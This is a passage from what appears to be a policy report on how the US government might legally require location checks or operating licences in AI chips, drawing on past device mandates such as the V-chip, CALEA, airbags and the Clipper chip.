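Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was asking for. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could call that the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model would look much more like an order for a new product.

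A similar distinction applies to safety components. Nvidia's chips already hold the keys needed for attestation, so an order for chips that respond to location checks would be for something close to the existing product. An order for thousands of new security blocks in the silicon would be more like the demand for retraining. New firmware that stops a chip when its licence lapses is harder to classify, because it needs no new circuits but changes what the buyer is getting.

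The government has some good arguments for the wider power. Title I lets it require any company it finds capable of performing a contract to accept one. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have taken this to cover products the company does not ordinarily make. The DPA's definition of "services" also includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover work on a new chip. The government would also have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute about court orders, whereas Congress wrote the DPA to compel companies.

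Baker replies that if Congress had meant to force companies to supply products they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Courts have lately been reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. Commerce's regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

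Baker's reading is more convincing for new silicon. The DPA is mainly meant to direct existing industrial capacity to defence needs, and a chip with thousands of new locks would take years to design however urgent the order. The government would have a reasonable case for using the DPA to require a location check that needs only firmware, but only on the chips it was buying.

Nvidia could also object that the component would make its product less safe, as it has argued about kill switches. A specialist quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* pointed out that the government had never used the DPA to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

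No court settled the question, because the Pentagon apparently dropped the threat within days and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, as Lawfare reported. A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and ask a judge for quick relief. A threat can still work without a court ruling, because many companies would rather negotiate than fight an order in court.

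### Subsidies, information and voluntary agreements

Title III lets the government pay for industrial capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. It suits hardened components better than Title I does, because few customers will pay for hardware that restricts them, so the engineering needs another source of funding. For instance, the government could pay a chipmaker to develop tamper-resistant packaging and attach conditions to the contract. LawAI thinks such conditions could help with tracking or licensing hardware.

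Before paying, the president must make several findings, including that industry cannot or will not meet the need in reasonable time without the money. That is true of hardened AI chips. The president must also find the technology essential to national defence, which administrations interpret broadly. In October 2026 President Trump made this finding for oil production and refining (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The limit on spending is stricter. The Congressional Research Service says that purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress. Fifty million dollars might pay for a prototype, but probably not for redesigning a leading chip.

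Section 705 of Title VII lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and BIS has mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries. The Biden administration's reporting rule for large training runs went further by requiring developers to report on an ongoing basis. Some Republicans and industry groups questioned whether this was legal. LawAI found their arguments weak but agreed that continuous reporting in peacetime was unusual. President Trump revoked the rule before any court had decided the matter.

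BIS could use section 705 to ask Nvidia for its sales records and for whatever Fleet Intelligence already collects about the location of chips. This would give the government much of what a registry would contain, including for chips in the United States. But if a chip cannot measure its own workload, Nvidia has no workload record to hand over, and a power to obtain information is a poor basis for making Nvidia build a way to measure it.

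Another part of Title VII lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. President Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Nvidia and AMD could use it to adopt the same location check at the same time, so neither would lose customers by going first. The provision has no expiry date, so it would survive a lapse in the rest of the act. But a company can refuse to take part.

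### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block, regulate, prohibit or "direct and compel" a wide range of transactions, as long as they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

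President Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs on almost all imports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act gives no power to impose tariffs. The majority read each verb in the statute as authorising a distinct action, and found that none covered raising revenue. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, and noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the act's half-century. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

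The ruling leaves some room for a component requirement, because a component raises no revenue and the words "direct and compel" remain in the statute. The main obstacle is that the statute requires a foreign interest. If Nvidia sells a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas, the sale may involve no foreign property.

A president could also try to restrict imports, before the chips are sold. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an order could admit only those that support location checks. This would affect the American market without regulating domestic sales. The president would have to explain how the order dealt with a foreign threat. Smuggling to China is such a threat, but most imported chips will stay in the United States, and BIS already controls those that leave. Nvidia would argue that the government was using a sanctions law to set a product standard,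 and the three justices who looked for historical precedent would be hard to persuade that the order was lawful. Such an import rule is possible, but it would be a more aggressive use of the statute than most.

### Bans on foreign technology

IEEPA has been used more successfully to keep foreign technology out. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can block deals in information and communications technology made or supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. It used this power in June 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

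In January 2025 it went further and issued a rule on internet-connected cars. The rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and certain communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers must declare that they comply, and some will have to redesign their vehicles. But the rule concerns who made the parts, so a carmaker can satisfy it with a communications unit that has poor security, as long as the supplier is trusted.

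Commerce can also approve a deal on conditions that reduce the risk. If a Chinese company wanted to sell AI chips to American data centres, Commerce could perhaps require a component that reported attempts to send data abroad. Commerce has no similar power over Nvidia, an American company.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a separate list of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before sale because they emit radio waves, if only as a by-product. Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise new equipment on the list, which includes products from Huawei and ZTE, and this effectively bans new models. However, the FCC can add equipment only after a finding by Congress or a national security body, and the list names equipment and suppliers to avoid without setting a specification that a safe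 device must meet.

A government might try to use such a ban to require a component, by declaring every AI chip without a location check a security risk. But the Commerce rules require a link to a foreign adversary. Requiring a component is also harder in practice than banning a supplier, for which officials need only identify the supplier and explain the danger. They would have to decide what the component should do, how well it should resist attack and who will test it, and then defend those choices against companies that know the technology better.

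Agencies can also refuse to buy from a supplier they distrust, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). A federal judge blocked one designation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An appeals court upheld the other in September by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These statutes let agencies exclude a company without ordering it to change its product, though a company that depends on federal business may change its product to regain that business.

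### The Trusted Platform Module

A government that cannot mandate a component can still require it in the products it buys. The best precedent is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys and records which software a computer loaded when it started. This lets the computer use the same kind of attestation as an AI chip.

An industry group that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM developed the TPM standard around 2000. In July 2007 the Pentagon told its departments that new computers should contain a TPM wherever the technology was available. Consumers had little interest in the chip then, but it spread through business laptops. From 2016 Microsoft required a newer version of the TPM in most new Windows 10 machines, and in 2021 it required that version for Windows 11. By then many computers had no separate TPM because Intel and AMD had built the same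 functions into their main processors.

The TPM, which the Pentagon wanted for its own machines, thus became standard in almost every new Windows PC without any law requiring it. The Pentagon was only partly responsible. The industry had already designed the TPM, and companies wanted it to protect data on stolen laptops. Microsoft's decision, nine years after the Pentagon's, had the widest effect.

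The TPM also mostly serves the computer's owner. A location check on an AI chip can also benefit its owner, as Google's tracking of its own chips shows, so a purchasing rule might well help such checks spread. But an operating licence offers the owner almost nothing, so hardly any private buyer would ask for one just because the Pentagon did.

### Standards for cryptographic modules

Federal agencies must also use approved cryptography to protect sensitive information. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, covers the hardware or software modules that hold keys and encrypt data. An accredited laboratory tests the maker's module, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the results and issues a certificate. Companies that sell only to private customers need no certificate, but banks and other cautious buyers often ask for one.

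The standard has four levels. At level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. A level 3 module must also erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover, and a level 4 module must detect attempts to get in from any direction. A hardened AI chip would need similar protections, so an agency could write "level 3" into a contract without inventing its own test. But the standard protects secrets from outsiders, so a module could pass even if its owner could switch off location reporting. The government would need a further test for that. Validation can also take more than a year, which is long compared with the life of an AI chip.

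### Conditions on subsidies and grants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support semiconductor factories in the United States. A company that takes the money generally may not expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The Commerce Department added conditions that Congress had not spelled out, such as requiring applicants for more than $150 million to explain how they would provide childcare for their workers.

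Commerce could in principle have attached a chip-security condition to its grants, but the money went mainly to companies that run factories, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung, rather than to designers such as Nvidia. A condition on TSMC would have had to forbid it from making customers' designs that lacked the component, and TSMC might have given up its multibillion-dollar grant rather than turn away its largest customers. Commerce had also signed most of the large awards by January 2025. An administration can reopen such deals, as the Trump administration did in August 2025 when it converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, but only if the company has reason to agree.

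A closer match is the framework for buying synthetic DNA that the White House issued in April 2024. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies or make it on a benchtop synthesiser, and either route could help someone build a dangerous virus. Under the framework, laboratories with federal research money could buy synthetic DNA or synthesisers only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences and check their customers.

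The framework placed requirements on buyers in order to change the product, and it needed no new statute. It had a good chance of working, because federally funded researchers are a large part of the market for custom DNA. But without a statute behind it, the president could change it without Congress. In May 2025, shortly after the purchasing rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Suppliers that had spent money on screening had to wait to learn what the new rule would require.

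A similar rule would be easy to write for AI chips. It could require universities with federal grants to buy only from makers whose chips support location checks. But universities buy few advanced chips compared with cloud companies, so Nvidia could ignore the requirement if meeting it were at all expensive.

### The government's share of demand

The Pentagon requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the 2027 financial year, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Pentagon's request is about 6 per cent of that, though the comparison is rough because both figures include more than chips and they cover different periods.

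The real share is probably smaller, because the Pentagon may not get the money. It asked for the $46 billion in a special budget bill that could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. On 5 December the White House budget director acknowledged that such a bill was probably no longer an option (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). The stopgap law also generally bars the Pentagon from starting new projects until Congress passes a full budget or makes an exception.

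A customer with 6 per cent of the market can still influence a product if the change is cheap. Nvidia would probably put a small security feature in every chip rather than make a separate version for the Pentagon, and it might do the same to meet an export condition. But the government would need a law or licence condition to make other customers turn the feature on.

The government could affect more chips by setting conditions for the cloud companies that rent it computing power. An agency could refuse to deal with any provider that did not have location checks on all its AI chips, including those serving private customers. The companies might accept a firmware check on these terms, but they would be much less likely to accept a costly component, because federal contracts are small compared with their other business. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and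 Oracle share, is worth at most $9 billion over several years, while Amazon alone planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026. The companies could also offer to put the component only in the separate data centres they already run for government work.

Another difficulty is that the Pentagon might not want operating licences in its own machines. In the Anthropic case, it argued that a supplier's continuing ability to influence a product was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. An operating licence from an outside issuer carries the same risk. The Pentagon could avoid this by holding the signing key for its own chips, but every private buyer would have the same reason to worry about who held the key to theirs.

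## Device mandates that took effect

No current law clearly lets the president require a component in every AI chip sold in America, but Congress could pass one that does. It has required components in televisions, telephone networks and cars, and two states have done the same for smartphones. The components nearly always reached the product, though often years late, and some achieved much less than the laws' sponsors had hoped.

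### UHF tuners

In 1952 the FCC opened 70 television channels in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band, adding to the 12 in the older very-high frequency (VHF) band. Most sets could receive only VHF. Viewers would not pay extra for a UHF tuner while there was little to watch on it, and UHF stations could not sell advertising without viewers. The number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 in 1954 to 75 in 1960, according to Webbink's *The Impact of UHF Promotion*.

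The FCC first tried making some cities all-UHF, which would have forced everyone there to buy new equipment. Viewers and station owners protested, and their representatives in Congress sided with them. Requiring a UHF tuner in every new television was politically easier because it spread the cost thinly across the country. Manufacturers still opposed it. According to a later article in Electronic Design, estimates of the extra cost in 1960 ranged from $10 to $25 a set.

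President Kennedy signed the All-Channel Receiver Act on 10 July 1962. The act gave the FCC power to require that televisions "be capable of adequately receiving" every channel set aside for broadcasting, but left the date and the technical details to the agency.

The FCC then needed a test standard, because a tuner adds electrical noise and a very cheap one might pick up a UHF station but show mostly snow. The agency asked the manufacturers' association to suggest a switchover date and acceptable figures for noise and sensitivity, according to a 1962 newsletter from NAEB, the educational broadcasters' association. The FCC eventually limited tuner noise to 14 decibels, which allowed a tuner to worsen the signal-to-noise ratio about 25-fold.

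The FCC issued its rule on 21 November 1962. Every television set shipped across state lines after 30 April 1964 had to receive UHF, which gave makers 17 months to redesign their products and sell off old stock. Certification for televisions has usually been light, with makers testing their own models and keeping records that the FCC can ask to see. Enforcement was also fairly simple, because the FCC could concentrate on a limited number of manufacturers and importers and did not have to inspect sets in people's homes.

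A mandate for AI chips could follow the same steps, and regulators would have even fewer designers to police. The test standard would be much harder to write. A laboratory can measure a tuner's noise in an afternoon, but to test a chip's location check, it would have to try to defeat the check as a smuggler would.

The tuners spread only as fast as people replaced their televisions. About 7 per cent of homes with a television could receive UHF in 1963, and 55 per cent could in 1969, five years after the deadline. Commercial UHF stations more than doubled, from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970. Webbink doubted that the law caused much of this growth, because VHF channels were running out and new stations often had no alternative to UHF. The share of UHF stations making a profit fell from 57 per cent in 1962 to 45 per cent in 1968.

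Webbink put the cost at $10 or more a set, or at least $550 million by 1968. By then there were 91 more UHF stations, including educational ones, so buyers had paid about $6 million for each. A small black-and-white station cost about $0.3 million to build. A subsidy looks much cheaper on these figures, but they predate Fox, which launched in 1986, largely on UHF stations. Webbink, writing only six years after the deadline, had thought a fourth national network unlikely even by 1980. Cable had also made UHF channels easier to receive by the time Fox launched, so the tuner was again not the only cause.

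### Digital tuners

In 2002, the FCC applied the 1962 act to digital television, a technology Congress had not been considering when it passed the law. Broadcasters were supposed to stop analogue transmissions by the end of 2006, which would free airwaves for emergency and wireless services. But a market could get an extension if at least 15 per cent of its television households could not receive digital programmes, and the country's 105 million television households bought only about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001.

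In August 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build digital tuners into new televisions, starting with the largest. Half of all sets of 36 inches or more needed one by July 2004, and 13-inch sets, the smallest covered, needed one by July 2007. A tuner initially cost an estimated $169 to $250, which was easier to absorb in the price of a big television. Production for the big sets would then make tuners cheaper for the small ones. Three manufacturers predicted that a tuner would cost $50 to $75 by 2007. The Consumer Electronics Association, which opposed the order, predicted that the cost would not fall for the foreseeable future.

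The association sued and lost. Roberts (2003) wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, two years before becoming chief justice. The association argued that Congress had meant only to help UHF. Roberts answered that the statute covered "all frequencies" and that courts should give broad words a broad meaning. The association also complained that the 85 per cent of households with cable or satellite would pay for a tuner they did not need. Roberts replied that a power of this kind means some buyers will pay for features they don't want, and that those households could buy a monitor without a tuner. He called the FCC's work on costs "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but accepted it.

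Part of that ruling relied on the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The part based on the statute's plain wording does not depend on that deference. The same wording could also limit the FCC. In 1980 the same court had struck down an order for better UHF reception because the act required only that sets receive channels "adequately". If Congress wanted a chip law to last, it could likewise name a broad capability, such as verifying a chip's location, and let an agency update the method. Huizenga's amendment to the Chip Security Act is narrower at first because it ties the initial requirements to existing techniques.

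The FCC later brought the last deadline forward to March 2007, and the main stations stopped analogue broadcasts in June 2009. The tuner rule did not help households with old televisions, so Congress set aside about $2 billion for coupons worth $40 each towards converter boxes. A chip mandate would similarly miss chips already in data centres, which would stay outside the system until they wore out unless their owners agreed to install a firmware update.

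### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required televisions of 13 inches or more to include a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The broadcaster sends the rating in a hidden part of the signal, and the television blanks the screen and mutes the sound if the rating exceeds the parent's limit. The feature was cheap to add because televisions already had to decode captions sent in the same part of the signal.

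The FCC proposed requiring the V-chip in half of new television models by July 1998 and in all of them a year later. Manufacturers said that a new model took 18 to 24 months to design. The FCC's *Technical Requirements To Enable Blocking of Video Programming Based on Program Ratings* (1998) moved the dates to July 1999 and January 2000 and adopted technical standards written by the industry. The FCC required no separate testing of the blocking feature because manufacturers could easily check it during design. The final deadline came almost four years after the law, even though the V-chip was much simpler than a hardened chip.

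Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found in a survey that 40 per cent of parents had a V-chip at home, but 53 per cent of those did not know it. Only 7 per cent of all parents had used one. This had risen to 15 per cent by 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011). The FCC concluded in 2007 that the device had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes.

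In a field experiment reported in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, Jordan and Woodard (2003) gave new televisions to 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10, without telling them what the study was about. They taught 58 of the mothers to program the V-chip and only showed the other families where the menu was. A year later, nine families had the V-chip switched on, 24 had tried it but no longer had it on, and 77 had never tried it. Training helped a little, as 36 per cent of the trained families tried the V-chip, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

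Setting the V-chip meant going through at least five menus. Several families missed the last step, locking it with a password, so it blocked nothing without their realising. When the researchers set it up for 28 families, the mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10 and most expected to keep using it. The group was small and had agreed to take part, and about a third of the families who never tried the V-chip said they didn't need it. Still, the awkward menus clearly put off some parents who would have liked the V-chip once it was set up.

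An AI chip could run a location check by default, so its owner wouldn't have to program anything. But if Commerce chose not to collect the results, the check could achieve as little as most V-chips, even if every exported chip had it.

The V-chip also relies on programme ratings to decide what to block, and those ratings can change without any change to the television. Congress let the industry write the ratings, with the FCC to step in if the industry failed to do so. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) asked whether children's programmes with gender identity themes should carry different ratings or descriptions. Senator Edward Markey objected in June that Congress had never authorised the agency to use the V-chip law to press for such labels. An operating licence for AI chips would invite similar disputes, because once the hardware was in place, a later administration could change who qualified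 without requiring chipmakers to build anything new.

### Location in emergency calls

A landline caller has a known address, but a mobile caller may not be able to tell the emergency operator where to send help. In 1996 the FCC required phone companies to be able to locate mobile callers to within 125 metres at least 67 per cent of the time by October 2001 (FindLaw's *GPS Update*). The FCC intended to let the companies choose how to reach that accuracy.

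The rule applied to every emergency call in an area from a fixed date. No company could replace all its customers' phones by then, so in practice companies had to use methods based in the network, such as comparing a phone's signal at several masts. Meanwhile, location technology in phones was improving fast. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) let companies introduce new phones gradually if the phones met a stricter accuracy standard. They had to be within 50 metres for 67 per cent of calls and 150 metres for 95 per cent, while network methods could have errors twice as large.

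Companies then asked for exceptions. In 2000 the FCC refused Sprint's request, granted VoiceStream's with conditions, and revised the timetable for everyone using new phones. By the end of 2005, 95 per cent of customers' phones had to be locatable. The FCC later proposed fines totalling about $3 million for three companies that missed this target.

The first standards worked poorly indoors. The FCC (2015) therefore required companies to locate callers within 50 metres for 40 per cent of calls after two years, rising to 80 per cent after six, and to prove their technology in an independent test bed. It later required them to measure a caller's height to within 3 metres for 80 per cent of indoor calls, so that an ambulance crew would know which floor to go to. In 2020 the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* kept the April 2021 and April 2023 deadlines for this standard despite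 a late proposal to weaken them.

The FCC excused the large companies from certifying that they had met the first of those deadlines when it arrived. Each company paid $100,000, which was less than a minute of its revenue, and promised to pass on whatever height information it had. Two commissioners called this "a bad deal for public safety" (Location Business News' *Rather Than Requiring Carriers to Certify This Year, FCC Kicks the Can*). Four years later, the FCC (2025) found that caller location had improved significantly since 2015 but that height information still fell short, although the technology had been tested in the test bed.

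The benefits are large but hard to measure. In 2024 the FCC forecast that using a caller's location to choose the right emergency centre would save 13,837 lives a year, assuming that help arrives a minute sooner.

An accuracy standard would suit AI chips. Commerce could require an exporter to confirm each week that 95 per cent of its chips were not in a forbidden country, and let companies compete to do it cheaply. Commerce would need to avoid the FCC's early mistake. A rule requiring every chip to answer a ping would exclude data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

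Phone locations were also used for purposes unrelated to emergencies. In 2018 and 2019, journalists found that phone companies had been selling customers' locations to other firms, and that some of the data had reached bounty hunters.

### Interception in telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is a closer parallel to an AI chip mandate because it put features into private equipment for the government's benefit rather than the customer's. Mobile phones and digital switches were making it harder for police to tap calls. The act required phone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to legally authorized investigators. Switch manufacturers had to supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

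Congress put several limits on this power. Officials could not require a specific design or stop a company from adopting a new service. A company that followed the industry's own published standard was in compliance. The police could not switch on an interception without a phone company employee taking part. A company did not have to decrypt messages if only the customer held the key, whereas the Clipper chip, which the government had proposed a year earlier, would have let government agencies hold copies of the keys.

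Congress also authorised $500 million for upgrades, mainly to equipment installed before 1995. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. This split was reasonable because owners could not have planned for a law that did not yet exist. If the United States wanted a component retrofitted to chips in domestic data centres, it could pay for the retrofits and leave chipmakers to cover the cost of including the component in later models.

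Officials still argued about what the design should do, even though the act barred them from dictating it. The industry published its standard in December 1997. The FBI then asked for nine more capabilities, the FCC ordered six of them, and phone companies went to court. The FCC moved the act's main deadline from October 1998 to June 2000. About ten years after the act passed, the FBI estimated that the required software was active on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches, but on about 90 per cent of newer mobile ones. If a chip law also leaves the standard to industry, Commerce and the chipmakers could easily spend the year before its deadline arguing over the standard.

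In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies and may have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

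The evidence only partly supports critics of built-in access, who took this as proof that it creates a target. The hackers had broken into much more of the companies' networks than the wiretap systems. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment, traced the break-ins it examined mainly to stolen passwords, and in one case to an unpatched flaw from 2018. The phone companies would have been vulnerable even without CALEA. But the wiretap systems kept lists of the people under surveillance in one place, and those lists are extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they show which of its spies have been discovered.

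In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They used interception functions that Ericsson had built into the network's switches. Vodafone had not bought the management system that would have let it use and audit those functions, so its staff did not notice when somebody else turned them on. A chipmaker that put a security feature in every chip but activated it only for export would create a similar risk, because owners of the other chips would be unlikely to monitor a feature they did not use.

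CALEA's requirement that an employee take part would be worth copying in any system of operating licences, so that no single official or intruder could switch off a data centre by sending a command.

### Airbags

Airbags took longer to mandate than any of the other components because the government repeatedly changed its position and carmakers kept going to court. Regulators first proposed in 1969 that cars should protect people automatically, as an airbag does, rather than rely on them to buckle a seat belt.

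In 1972 an appeals court sent back an early version of the rule. The court accepted that the government could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, but it found that the regulations described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. A chip rule that required "tamper resistance" without defining the attacks a chip must resist would have the same weakness.

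The 1977 version of the US rule on crash protection let carmakers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened automatically. By 1981 they planned to use the belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and most of those belts would have been easy to detach. The Reagan administration concluded that the rule might save too few lives to justify its cost of about $1 billion, and cancelled it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress specifically required airbags. They became compulsory in new cars in September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

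Companies covered by the Chip Security Act will probably also choose the cheapest method that Commerce accepts. For many American cloud companies that would be a signed statement, roughly comparable to carmakers' detachable seat belts. The 1983 ruling would give some protection to a mandate issued under an ordinary safety law, because a new administration would need good reasons to cancel it. It would help less with export controls, which courts have little power to review.

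The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. The estimate comes from a statistical model, but it is based on decades of crash data and is by far the best-measured success among these mandates. Airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. One cause was the official test, which required a very forceful airbag to protect an unbelted, adult-sized dummy at 30 miles an hour. Regulators eased the test in 1997, and these deaths fell sharply in newer cars.

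A component in every product can also spread one supplier's mistake widely. In the United States, carmakers have had to recall about 67 million airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata because some explode and throw out metal fragments, which have killed at least 28 Americans. A flaw in Nvidia's security firmware could spread just as widely, although an update would fix it much faster than a recall.

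### Anti-theft locks in smartphones

Minnesota passed the first American law requiring a kill switch in smartphones in May 2014, and California passed a stricter one that August. Both applied from July 2015. California's law required that owners be able to disable a stolen phone remotely, that the lock survive a factory reset, and that the phone prompt a new owner to turn the feature on. Owners could decline, and could unlock a phone they recovered. A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the feature risked a fine of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

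California gave phone makers only ten months to comply, but they had already done most of the work. Apple had introduced its Activation Lock in September 2013, after pressure from prosecutors in New York and San Francisco. In April 2014 the main phone makers and networks promised to offer similar tools by July 2015. Laws in just two states affected phones sold across the country, because phone makers didn't want to make a separate model for California.

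Consumer Reports estimated that the number of phones stolen from Americans fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, before either law took effect. Supporters of the laws cited this fall. The laws cannot have caused it directly, although the threat of them may have led the companies to act sooner.

The evidence that the lock itself reduced theft is stronger. Officials compared the six months before and after Apple introduced it. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38 per cent, while robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have an equivalent, rose by 12 per cent. A general fall in crime would have affected both brands. But Samsung phones were also becoming more common, and some thieves may have switched to them, in which case some of the robberies that iPhone owners avoided happened to Samsung owners instead. By 2015 both brands had locks and other causes of crime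 had changed, so the effect of the laws is very hard to isolate. The laws probably helped most those people who would never have turned on a lock without a prompt.

Locks did not end the trade in stolen phones. London police recorded about 117,000 phone thefts in 2024, more than before the pandemic. Thieves can sell a locked phone for parts or trick the owner into unlocking it, and in 2025 police broke up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China. A smuggled AI chip that shut itself down would probably lose more of its value than a locked phone does, because few buyers would want it for parts. But the smuggler would have more money to spend on breaking the lock.

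The phone lock is popular because it protects owners from thieves and the owner controls it. An AI chip smuggler is usually the chip's owner, so a lock controlled by the owner would deter warehouse theft but not diversion. To stop diversion, the maker or the government would have to control the lock, an arrangement phone buyers have never had to accept.

Lead times in the table below run from the law or order to the last main deadline for new products, unless otherwise noted.

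| Component | Purpose | Who controlled it | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF tuner | Create an audience for new channels | Viewer | 22 months | In 55% of homes with a television after five years; modest help to stations |
| Digital tuner | Free airwaves by ending analogue broadcasts | Viewer | About 4½ years | Analogue ended in 2009; old sets needed subsidised converters |
| V-chip | Let parents block programmes | Parent, using the industry's ratings | Almost 4 years | In nearly every new set; 15% of parents had used it by 2007 |
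| Emergency-call location | Find callers quickly | Phone company | 5 years to the first deadline | Much better location; height still unreliable in 2025 |
| Network interception | Carry out lawful wiretaps | Phone company, on legal demand | 5 years 8 months | Slow adoption; hackers copied some wiretap information in 2024 |
| Airbag | Protect people in crashes | Nobody; it works automatically | About 7 years from the 1991 law, 29 from the first proposal | About 50,000 lives saved by 2017; more than 290 deaths caused |
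| Smartphone lock | Make stolen phones worthless | Owner | 10 to 14 months | Fewer thefts at first, mostly before the laws took effect |

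## Device mandates that failed or stalled

The US government designed the Clipper chip in the early 1990s to encrypt phone calls while leaving police a way to listen. No law required anyone to use it, and officials failed in their hope of making it the standard. The chip barely reached buyers, unlike airbags, V-chips and smartphone locks, which all eventually did. Nvidia cites it as a warning against government controls in its own products.

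### The Clipper chip

Until the 1970s, almost no one but governments and armed forces used strong encryption. By the early 1990s companies wanted it for their computer networks, and the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) feared they would no longer be able to read what they intercepted. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. Phone makers would get an encryption algorithm from the NSA that was stronger than most commercial ones, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's secret key, an arrangement called key escrow.

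The government split each chip's key in two and gave one half to its standards institute and the other to the Treasury, so that neither could listen alone. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. Each chip then sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, obtain both halves of that chip's key, and use them to decrypt the call.

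*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how officials planned to spread the voluntary Clipper chip by buying so many phones containing it that the rest of the market would follow. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its new secure phone. The Pentagon later hoped to spread the TPM in much the same way.

Only two of the 320 public comments the standards institute received were positive, and in a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. Many people did not trust the government with the keys, and some suspected that it would later ban other kinds of encryption. Companies complained that the chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. A trade association of 26 large computer companies, including Apple, IBM and even AT&T, criticised the plan. Blaze recalls two other practical objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Criminals had little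 reason to use a system that the government had announced it could read, and industry had little reason to buy encryption hardware when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software.

The government made Clipper's technology a federal standard anyway in February 1994. That June Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in it. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block of data for the police looked valid, but it tested this with a checksum of only 16 bits. About one random block in 65,536 would pass, so a user could have a computer generate blocks until one passed. The NSA's strong encryption would still protect the message, but the police would find only nonsense in the block. On the device Blaze tested, the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but practical for email.

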